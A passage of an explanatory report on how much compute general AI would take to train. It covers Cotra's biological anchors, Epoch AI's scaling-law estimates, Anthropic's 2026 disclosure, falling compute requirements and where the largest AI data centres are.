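- examples: 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10¹⁰
- length of each example: 3,600 seconds
- compute per second of experience: 10¹¹ FLOP
- total: about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For a transformative model, Cotra assumed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She was most uncertain about the horizon. It might be years, because the model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution may have needed whole generations to select for that ability. But it might be much shorter if people can give the model feedback along the way, or if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. She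 therefore used three ranges: up to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so if the idea worked, a model that learned video games as a person does should have cost only about $2 million to train, but nobody had managed to build one.

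| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10²⁸ instead of 10²⁷ because Cotra reduced the probability of low values. DeepMind had already used 10²³ FLOP to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and she reasoned that if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. She applied the same argument less strongly to amounts up to 10²⁷.

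With these weights, the middle of the combined estimate is close to the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s would take about 1.4 million years to do that much computation. Adding more chips would not be enough, because each training step can't start until the one before it finishes. Epoch AI estimates that these delays would limit a single run on modern chips to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

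Cotra expected the gap to close as methods improved, chips became cheaper and companies spent more. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the largest training run would eventually cost up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050, with a median date of 2052.

### Estimates from scaling laws and costs

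Epoch AI's direct approach does not rely on biology. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent as the human. They measure how hard it is to tell the two apart by how much of the model's output a judge needs to see. For instance, if a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a model's play from a grandmaster's, the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, since nearly all games end sooner.

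This measure is connected to pretraining loss. People are not fully predictable, so even a perfect model of human writing would have some loss. The further a model's loss is above that floor, the more evidence each token gives a judge that a machine wrote it. If the distance halves, the judge has to read twice as much. Barnett and Besiroglu used a 2022 scaling law from DeepMind to work out how much compute it takes to reach a given distance:

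loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here E is the floor, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants fitted to real runs.

Epoch AI later published its assumptions for a model that writes scientific papers. A human judge should need about 21,000 tokens to recognise the model's work, the middle of a range from 2,000 to 222,000, and people need about 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge. Putting these central values through the formula gives:

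- tokens a perfect judge would need: 21,000 ÷ 53 = about 400
- largest distance from the floor that keeps the judge below 90% confidence for that long: about 0.004
- compute needed to get that close: roughly 10³⁵ FLOP

The estimate is extremely sensitive to its assumptions. On this curve, training a model to fool a judge for ten times as many tokens takes about three million times the compute. Epoch AI's range for the number of tokens is therefore enough to spread the estimate over 13 orders of magnitude.

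The method's estimate is also closer to a maximum than a best guess, because an AI can be good at a task without doing it the way people do. A Go program can beat every human player even if its play is easy to tell apart from a human's. To allow for this, Epoch AI moved its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would turn 10³⁵ into about 10³². Combined with trends in spending, chips and methods, the model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, 23 years earlier than Cotra's. Epoch AI presented this date as what the trends implied, not as its overall view.

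*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, made a rougher estimate in dollars. Barak considered a system that could do above-average work in many remote jobs, and assumed that making language models bigger would be enough to build it. Results on a large collection of test tasks suggested that such a system would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters.

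A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so the cost of training rises with the square of its size. GPT-3, with roughly 0.1 trillion parameters, cost about $5 million. A model with 10 trillion parameters would cost 10,000 times as much, or $50 billion, and one with 100 trillion would cost $5 trillion. Barak thought a system costing more than $100 billion might never be built. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, so scaling it up by the same factors gives 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP, far less than most of Cotra's anchors.

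Barak also expected running costs to be a problem. He estimated that the 10-trillion-parameter model would cost $100 to $1,000 to do an hour of human work, including the tokens it would use to think and to attempt each task several times. Size alone might not make the model reliable either. A model that is right 95% of the time at each step is likely to make a mistake in a task with more than 20 steps.

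### Objections to the anchors

Many critics thought the brain was the wrong starting point. Barak saw no reason for artificial networks to get the same ability from each parameter as brains do, since the networks seem to make up for weaker reasoning by learning from huge amounts of data. Eliezer Yudkowsky also distrusted the anchors and argued that someone would probably find a new approach that made the calculation irrelevant.

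Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. Karnofsky agreed with many of the complaints about the method's weaknesses but still found it useful for setting bounds on AI timelines, as he had argued in an earlier essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

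The case for an upper bound is fairly strong. Cotra estimates that training AlphaStar took less compute than the world's animal brains used in one second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. The case for a lower bound was weaker in 2020 because no company had tried a training run anywhere near 10²⁶ FLOP, so the absence of transformative AI was little evidence of what such a run could do.

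Barnett and Besiroglu objected that the anchors cover more than 20 orders of magnitude and that the method makes no predictions about earlier milestones, so nobody can test it along the way. Their own estimate is hardly narrower. But a wide range of compute estimates has a limited effect on forecast dates, because at the rate of growth Cotra expected, needing 1,000 times as much compute would delay transformative AI by only about five years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, notes that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the medium-horizon one would barely change the forecast. The range matters much more for who would control general AI, because at any given time a factor of 1,000 can determine whether dozens of companies could train it or none could.

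Cotra's estimates were explicitly for the methods of 2020, and she allowed for gradual improvement. Yudkowsky objected that progress might not be gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new approach had replaced deep learning by early 2026, but ordinary improvements had come much faster than Cotra assumed. Correcting the growth rates in a later version of the model brought its forecast forward to 2030. So Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late, but so far the reason has been steady progress with existing methods.

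### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and many took considerably less compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point on X that day and said that outsiders usually overestimated the compute behind Claude. The figure includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't low simply because it omits the later stages of training.

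Anthropic did not give figures for individual models, and "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from outside the companies, commented on backslashN's post that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more. The statement also covers only released models. Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models from August to November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The last of them scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

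Nesov's estimates show how an outsider can make several plausible assumptions and end up several times too high. He had guessed that models in the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, partly from Anthropic's prices and the probable cost of running them. After the disclosure, he concluded that the models were probably smaller, with about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, that they were trained on less text per parameter, and that Anthropic's chips ran them less efficiently than he had assumed. He also cut his guess for the training cluster from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. These revised figures are still guesses.

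Other developers may need more compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although it doesn't have their data. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, so a law that applies only to runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models. Estimates of rivals' compute, such as Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, may have the same weaknesses as the estimates for Claude.

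### How the estimates compare with today's models

A FLOP achieves more with the methods of 2026 than it did in 2020, so comparing 10²⁶ FLOP directly with Cotra's anchors would be unfair. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that methods have become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would become about 700 times as efficient in six years, and 10²⁶ FLOP today would achieve as much as about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020. This is more than the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ but less than a hundredth of the short-horizon median of 10³¹.

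Cotra gave the two lowest anchors a combined weight of only 25%, but they were the most accurate if today's models are nearly general AI. The higher anchors could still be right if the models lack something important, such as the ability to keep learning as people do. Researchers don't agree on how close the models are to general AI, so the comparison can't show which anchors are right.

Evidence on horizon length also favours the lower estimates. Cotra uses "horizon" to mean how long training has to wait for feedback, not how long a task the finished model can do. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds without being general AI, which would rule out the short-horizon anchor, but that argument is about task length. Language models learn mostly by predicting one token at a time, and by early 2026 they could do some tasks that take people many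 hours. Some researchers had told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute, and so far they look closer to the truth than those who expected models to need months of experience per example.

A different problem with the direct approach is that a model can improve without getting better at imitating text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a general measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which the direct approach leaves out. This supports Epoch AI's decision to treat its estimate as an upper bound, and suggests that the true requirement could be far lower.

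Loss has also stopped following the old trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that from early 2026 loss fell about seven times as fast as between 2022 and 2025. The figures measure how well the models predict OpenAI's own code, so other kinds of text might show a different pattern. Even so, the results are a reason not to estimate how much compute a future model will need from a 2022 scaling law, which describes the methods of that time.

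Barak's figures were more accurate but still look high. The estimate given earlier implies that a Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have roughly 640 billion active parameters, well below 10 trillion. Running costs also turned out lower than Barak feared. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 imply a cost of $1 to $10 for software work that takes a person an hour, although this covers only tasks the model can do.

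### Why one training run understates the need

A developer has to do much more than train the final model. Suppose it has 1.7 million H100e and uses them all for training at 40% utilisation:

- useful speed: 1.7 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s
- seconds in a year: 3.15 × 10⁷
- total: about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 0.5% of that total. If the whole fleet could work on one model at once, the run would take less than two days.

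This fits reasonably well with what is known about how developers use compute. If half of the fleet were used for research, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, research would use about 10²⁸ FLOP a year. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. A tenth of 10²⁸ FLOP is enough for ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a large developer may well train several models a year, some of them larger than that.

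Most of the rest of the research compute goes to experiments and generating training data. Developers learn from this work how to train a capable model with only 10²⁶ FLOP, so a smaller final run can result from using more compute beforehand. McCandlish likewise described compute as an important foundation for AI research, even though individual runs were smaller than outsiders thought.

The compute needed to train general AI therefore depends on whether the developer already has the method. If the final run took 10²⁶ FLOP, a group that had the method and the data could complete it in a year with about 8,000 H100s. The first developer to work out the method might use 100 times as much compute, or 10²⁸ FLOP, in a single year of research. Part of that would go to other products and failed ideas, so a lucky or unusually skilled team might need much less. The compute for the final run is still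 a poor guide to how many organisations could reach general AI first, and a better guide to how many could follow once the method leaked or someone published it.

### Why do brains need so little training?

Steven Byrnes, who thinks a gaming PC could eventually run a human-level AI, points to a puzzle: the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for language models. A brain learns with the same hardware it uses to think. The 29-day run described earlier used 100,000 H100s, which together did 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. One copy of a model with 640 billion active parameters needs about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second, so training that model takes about three million times as much computing speed as running one copy.

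The gap is smaller when measured in total FLOP, because a person learns for decades and a training run lasts months at most. A brain's training takes as much compute as a billion seconds of thinking. For the language model, 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute would run one copy for about 8 trillion seconds, roughly 8,000 times as long.

One possible explanation is that evolution did much of the brain's training in advance. If all of evolution counts, the brain took up to 10⁴¹ FLOP to train instead of 10²⁴, and language models look extremely efficient. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so it can't contain much detailed knowledge. People may mainly inherit a very good way of learning. If so, AI researchers might be able to find something similar without repeating evolution's search.

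Some of the gap also reflects what developers want from a model. A language model learns about far more subjects than any one person does. Millions of people may also use it, so it makes sense to train with more compute if the result is a smaller model that costs less to run. A developer who wanted only one artificial expert, with one person's knowledge, might need less compute.

Nobody knows how to train a general AI with as little compute as a person uses to learn. If someone found a way, 1,000 H100s could perform the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime in about a month. Renting them would cost $1 million to $2 million at the prices used earlier, which many companies and universities could afford.

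## How fast do the compute requirements fall?

The training compute needed for a given capability has recently fallen about sixfold a year, according to the most careful estimate, though anything from almost no change to a 50-fold yearly fall is plausible. At the sixfold rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would require less than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now, which a small company could afford. Developers with few chips may save less, because some new methods help mainly in large training runs.

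### Putting many tests on one scale

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Better model designs, better training data and new kinds of training all count. Researchers measure it by tracking how much compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability. This is hard over several years, because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, soon become too easy. Models from 2020 would have scored near zero on a test that suits those of 2025.

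Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by linking tests through the models that took several of them. If an old model and a newer one both took an easy test, and the newer one also took a hard test along with the latest model, researchers can compare the oldest with the latest. The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fit them all with one formula:

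score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%.

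One number can't describe everything a model does. Claude models, for instance, do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. But the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, also fits the scale, even though it wasn't used to build it. Each extra unit of capability corresponds to tasks about 40 times as long.

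A second formula separates better methods from larger training runs:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the method. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. They then worked out b for other models and found how fast it rose among the most capable ones:

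- yearly rise in b: 0.297
- average k: 0.168
- yearly saving in compute: e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 times

If training compute stayed fixed, better methods would therefore add about 0.3 units of capability a year. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so better methods account for a little over half of the improvement and larger training runs for most of the rest.

The estimate depends heavily on k, as the results for each generation show. The brackets give 95% ranges.

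| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly saving among the most capable models | Yearly saving among the most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |
| Average k | 0.168 | 6× | 9× |

The low k for Llama 3.1 gives such a high rate because, if extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Each generation has only four models, so a different set could easily change the average. The last column follows the models with the best methods at each date rather than the most capable models, because some of the most capable owe their capability partly to very large training runs.

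A reasoning model can match an older model that took more compute to train, but it needs more chips to run, so part of the compute saved in training is spent on running the model instead. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It also found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around that time, when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models write out long reasoning. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which allowed only five attempts at each programming task and no outside tools.

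### Catching up with a known capability

A developer who wants to match an existing model can copy much of what the leader did, so estimates of the yearly fall in compute requirements are higher for catching up. One analyst tracked over time the least training compute that any model had used to reach each score on a general index of AI performance. This minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how the analyst averaged the results. The analyst's best guess was a factor of about 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

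A critic objected that two inefficient models had inflated the result. Many researchers think that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. A later model can match such a model with much less compute just by using methods that better developers already had. The critic therefore wanted separate rates for catching up with models like Grok 3 and for catching up with the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

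The analyst repeated the calculation without the two models. The lower figure stayed at 16, and the higher one fell from about 58 to 44. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the method unreliable because the rates for individual scores ranged from barely above 1 to over 19,000.

Newer models may also look better than they are if developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind or the questions leaked into their training data. The calculation leaves out many closed models because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they took.

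The critic and the analyst ended up with similar expectations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The critic predicted that a year later a model could match it with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of nearly 13 times, and the analyst thought this quite likely too. A rate of 10 to 20 times a year is therefore reasonable for imitators, but it counts only the imitator's own training run. If the imitator learns from a leading model's outputs, it also depends on the compute used to train that model. Ho and colleagues left models trained this way out of their estimate for this reason.

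### Methods that save more in larger runs

All of these rates assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed well-known innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed, and could explain an efficiency gain of less than 10 times. They estimated from other studies that the innovations they hadn't tested multiplied this by less than 10, for a total gain of less than 100 times, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

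They then compared two designs at several sizes: the LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text, and the transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. When they extended that trend to the largest runs of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the switch to transformers.

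A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5 times a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5 times a year. Anyone who trained only very small models would therefore have gained much less than the usual average suggests. A company with 1,000 H100s would train much larger models than the ones in these experiments, so its gain would probably be between 1.5 and 2.5 times a year.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the model. In Davidson's made-up numbers, the method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A company that discovered the method when its runs were small, but measured the saving only after they had grown, would credit the method with the whole factor of 4, including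 the part that came from using larger runs.

Davidson's own question is whether AI could keep improving AI quickly without more chips. He thinks scale dependence matters little for that question, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before their training runs have grown much. In another of his invented examples, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP with the previous year's methods, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. Measured in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they reduce it by a factor of 2.5. The correction is small because the two runs differ by a factor of only three. It could be large for a startup or university, which may have a thousandth of a leading company's compute.

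### What OpenAI's loss figures add

The OpenAI loss figures above come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. The 13 models date back to GPT-3.5, and OpenAI kept the test code out of their training.

A model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Losses of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76 correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

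Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at METR, found the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the loss, which fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the lines.

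OpenAI may have caused the break by finding better methods, training larger models, or putting more code into the training data. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for another possibility, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then the company also had enough spare chips to make several larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks it should be the default until there is a better one.

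The earlier figures fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI was catching up, the fast rate won't last. Loss fell by an average of only about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76.

Some of the break might come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they were, and progress before 2026 would look too slow. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges its sample of test text is small.

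Techkoll reports that two broader measures of capability, Epoch AI's index and METR's, show no matching change in trend in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when they reason, so scores can rise while loss stays the same. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning had this effect on Anthropic's models. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though this is less clear than for OpenAI's.

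Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress isn't reflected in lower loss. It covers open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure the same holds for the leading closed models.

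As Raschka points out, OpenAI's chart shows when each model came out but not how many FLOP it took, and this is its most important gap for estimating compute. Loss could have fallen seven times faster just because the runs were larger, with no gain in efficiency. The figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but they don't justify multiplying the sixfold rate by seven.

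### An example two years ahead

Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, about the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. At six times a year, the requirement after two years is:

- compute: 10²⁶ ÷ 36 = 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- speed of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation: 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s
- time: 7 million seconds, or about 80 days

At the rental prices used earlier, this would cost about $3 million to $6 million, compared with $100 million to $210 million for the original run. Other rates give very different answers:

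| Yearly saving | Compute after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.5 years | $46–93 million |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 320 days | $12–23 million |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 days | $3–6 million |
| 9× | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 days | $1.3–2.6 million |
| 20× | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 days | $0.3–0.5 million |

Chips also improve, but much more slowly. Epoch AI has estimated that price-performance, the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys, improves by roughly 30% a year. Over two years this would cut the rent by a further 40%, to about $2 million to $3 million at the sixfold rate. Cheaper chips help small and large developers in the same proportion, which isn't true of every new method.

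The 80-day estimate is too optimistic because smaller runs save proportionally less compute. In Davidson's invented example, the saving shrinks by a factor of about 1.3 each time the run becomes ten times smaller. If the whole 36-fold saving shrank at that rate, the small developer would get a saving of about 25-fold and need 115 days. If, more pessimistically, a factor of six in the saving appeared only in runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would get only a sixfold saving. Its 1,000 chips would then need 16 months, which is longer than the year that Epoch AI treats as the practical maximum for one run, so it would have to rent more chips or wait for better methods.

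Nobody has published measurements that would decide between these cases. Ho and colleagues suspected that the saving might be larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but had too little data to test this. Developers could find out by training small models with both their old and new methods, and Davidson wants AI companies to publish such comparisons.

The example also leaves out the much larger cost of the research behind the final run.

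### More developers or stronger leaders?

Falling compute requirements have two opposite effects on who controls AI. More developers can afford to reach a given level of capability, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Every developer also gets more from the compute it already has, which they call the performance effect, so the largest developers can build more capable systems than before. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others follow later.

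The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much later. Suppose a leader trains its models with 1,000 times as much compute as a small developer, and both use equally good methods:

- the leader's advantage: 0.168 × ln(1,000) = 1.16 units
- the small developer's yearly gain from better methods: 0.297 units
- time to reach the leader's present level: 3.9 years

An advantage of 1.16 units is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. After 3.9 years the small developer has what the leader has now, but the leader has improved by the same amount and is still 1.16 units ahead. The delay shrinks to 2.3 years if requirements fall 20-fold a year for imitators, and grows if the best methods work poorly in small runs.

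Epoch AI's index shows both effects. GPT-4 scored about 126 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that anyone with a single H100 chip could run, scored 131. The margins of error overlap, but Gemma was at least roughly as capable as GPT-4. By then the leading companies had much better models, such as OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.

Leads at the top of the index have become shorter. GPT-4 stayed first for about a year, according to Epoch AI, and the next longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. This is evidence that the largest developers are competing closely, not that small ones are catching up. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had made the ten highest-scoring models, and all four had very large amounts of compute.

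Large developers also tend to use their savings to do more instead of spending less. OpenAI expects cheaper AI to increase total use because more work becomes worth doing. It also describes its own efficiency gains as an advantage that compounds. The company has an interest in telling investors this, but the leading developers have bought more chips as their models became more efficient.

So far, the performance effect has determined who leads, and the access effect has spread older capabilities after roughly two years. General AI might make the access effect matter more, because it is a fixed standard. Once a small developer's model can do a human expert's work, it can do so no matter how far ahead the leader is. But the leader's advantage would still matter where the two developers compete directly, such as in cyberattack and defence or in improving AI itself.

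## Where would general AI be trained and run?

If developers built general AI with today's methods, they would most likely train it in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there. The largest single site now holds the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100 chips. But a month-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need less than a tenth of that site's compute, and the finished model could run on a few linked chips almost anywhere.

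### The largest sites in late 2026

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre by compute and power, according to Epoch AI. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. Abilene, in Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a programme of new data centres for OpenAI. New Carlisle, in Indiana, is part of Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic.

| | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene | New Carlisle |
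|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia B200 and B300 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | Amazon Trainium2 |
| Compute | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,019,000 H100e | 818,000 H100e |
| Power for computing | 1,246 MW | 824 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Land clearing began | February 2025 | May 2024 | February 2024 |
| First building running | October 2025 | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Expected growth | 1.8 million H100e in early 2027 | none at this site | 1.7 million H100e in early 2028 |

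New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but has less compute, because Amazon's chips do less arithmetic per watt. Cooling and other equipment add another 20–50% to the power a site needs.

Builders open these sites in stages. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* page describes eight buildings, each with about 127,000 H100e. The first was running 16 months after land clearing began, and the last two probably started in November 2026. The 18 buildings now running at New Carlisle took about 32 months, according to the dates in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. SpaceXAI was much faster, with its first 110,000 processors working about eight months after it began clearing land next to an existing building.

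Part of that speed came from not waiting for the electricity grid. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the company installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval sooner there. Abilene also has its own gas-fired power plant.

Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company filings, often by counting the cooling units on a roof and calculating how much heat they can remove. About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is accurate enough to identify the largest sites, but not always to rank them. In early November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle above Colossus 2 by power.

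Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's older site, Colossus 1, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e, so Colossus 2 represents almost four doublings in 27 months. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power has grown more slowly than compute because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. If construction goes to plan, Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028.

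### Why training needs closely linked chips

To train a large model, a developer divides the chips into groups and gives each group a full copy of the model and a different portion of text. Each group calculates how to change every parameter so that its copy predicts its portion better. The groups then average these changes and apply the average to every copy before starting on the next portion, so the copies stay identical.

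The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, shows how much data this involves. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and, late in training, about 16 million tokens per step:

- arithmetic per step: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10⁷) = 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP
- speed of the chips at 40% utilisation: 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- time per step: about 6 seconds
- size of the changes, at two bytes per parameter: about 800 gigabytes

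Each group therefore has to share about 800 gigabytes of changes every six seconds. A home internet connection that sends 100 megabits a second would need 18 hours to upload that much. The chips within a group need even faster links. The model is too big for one chip, so each chip holds part of it, and the chips exchange intermediate results many times during a step.

Running a model needs far less communication than training it, because each copy can answer its own users independently. Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Users send and receive mostly text, which any internet connection can carry. Operators can therefore put these chips wherever they find power or customers, although batching requests still favours large data centres.

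### Shares by country

Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. Epoch estimates from customs data that about 10% of the world's AI compute is in China, including chips made there, and about 18% is in countries other than the United States and China.

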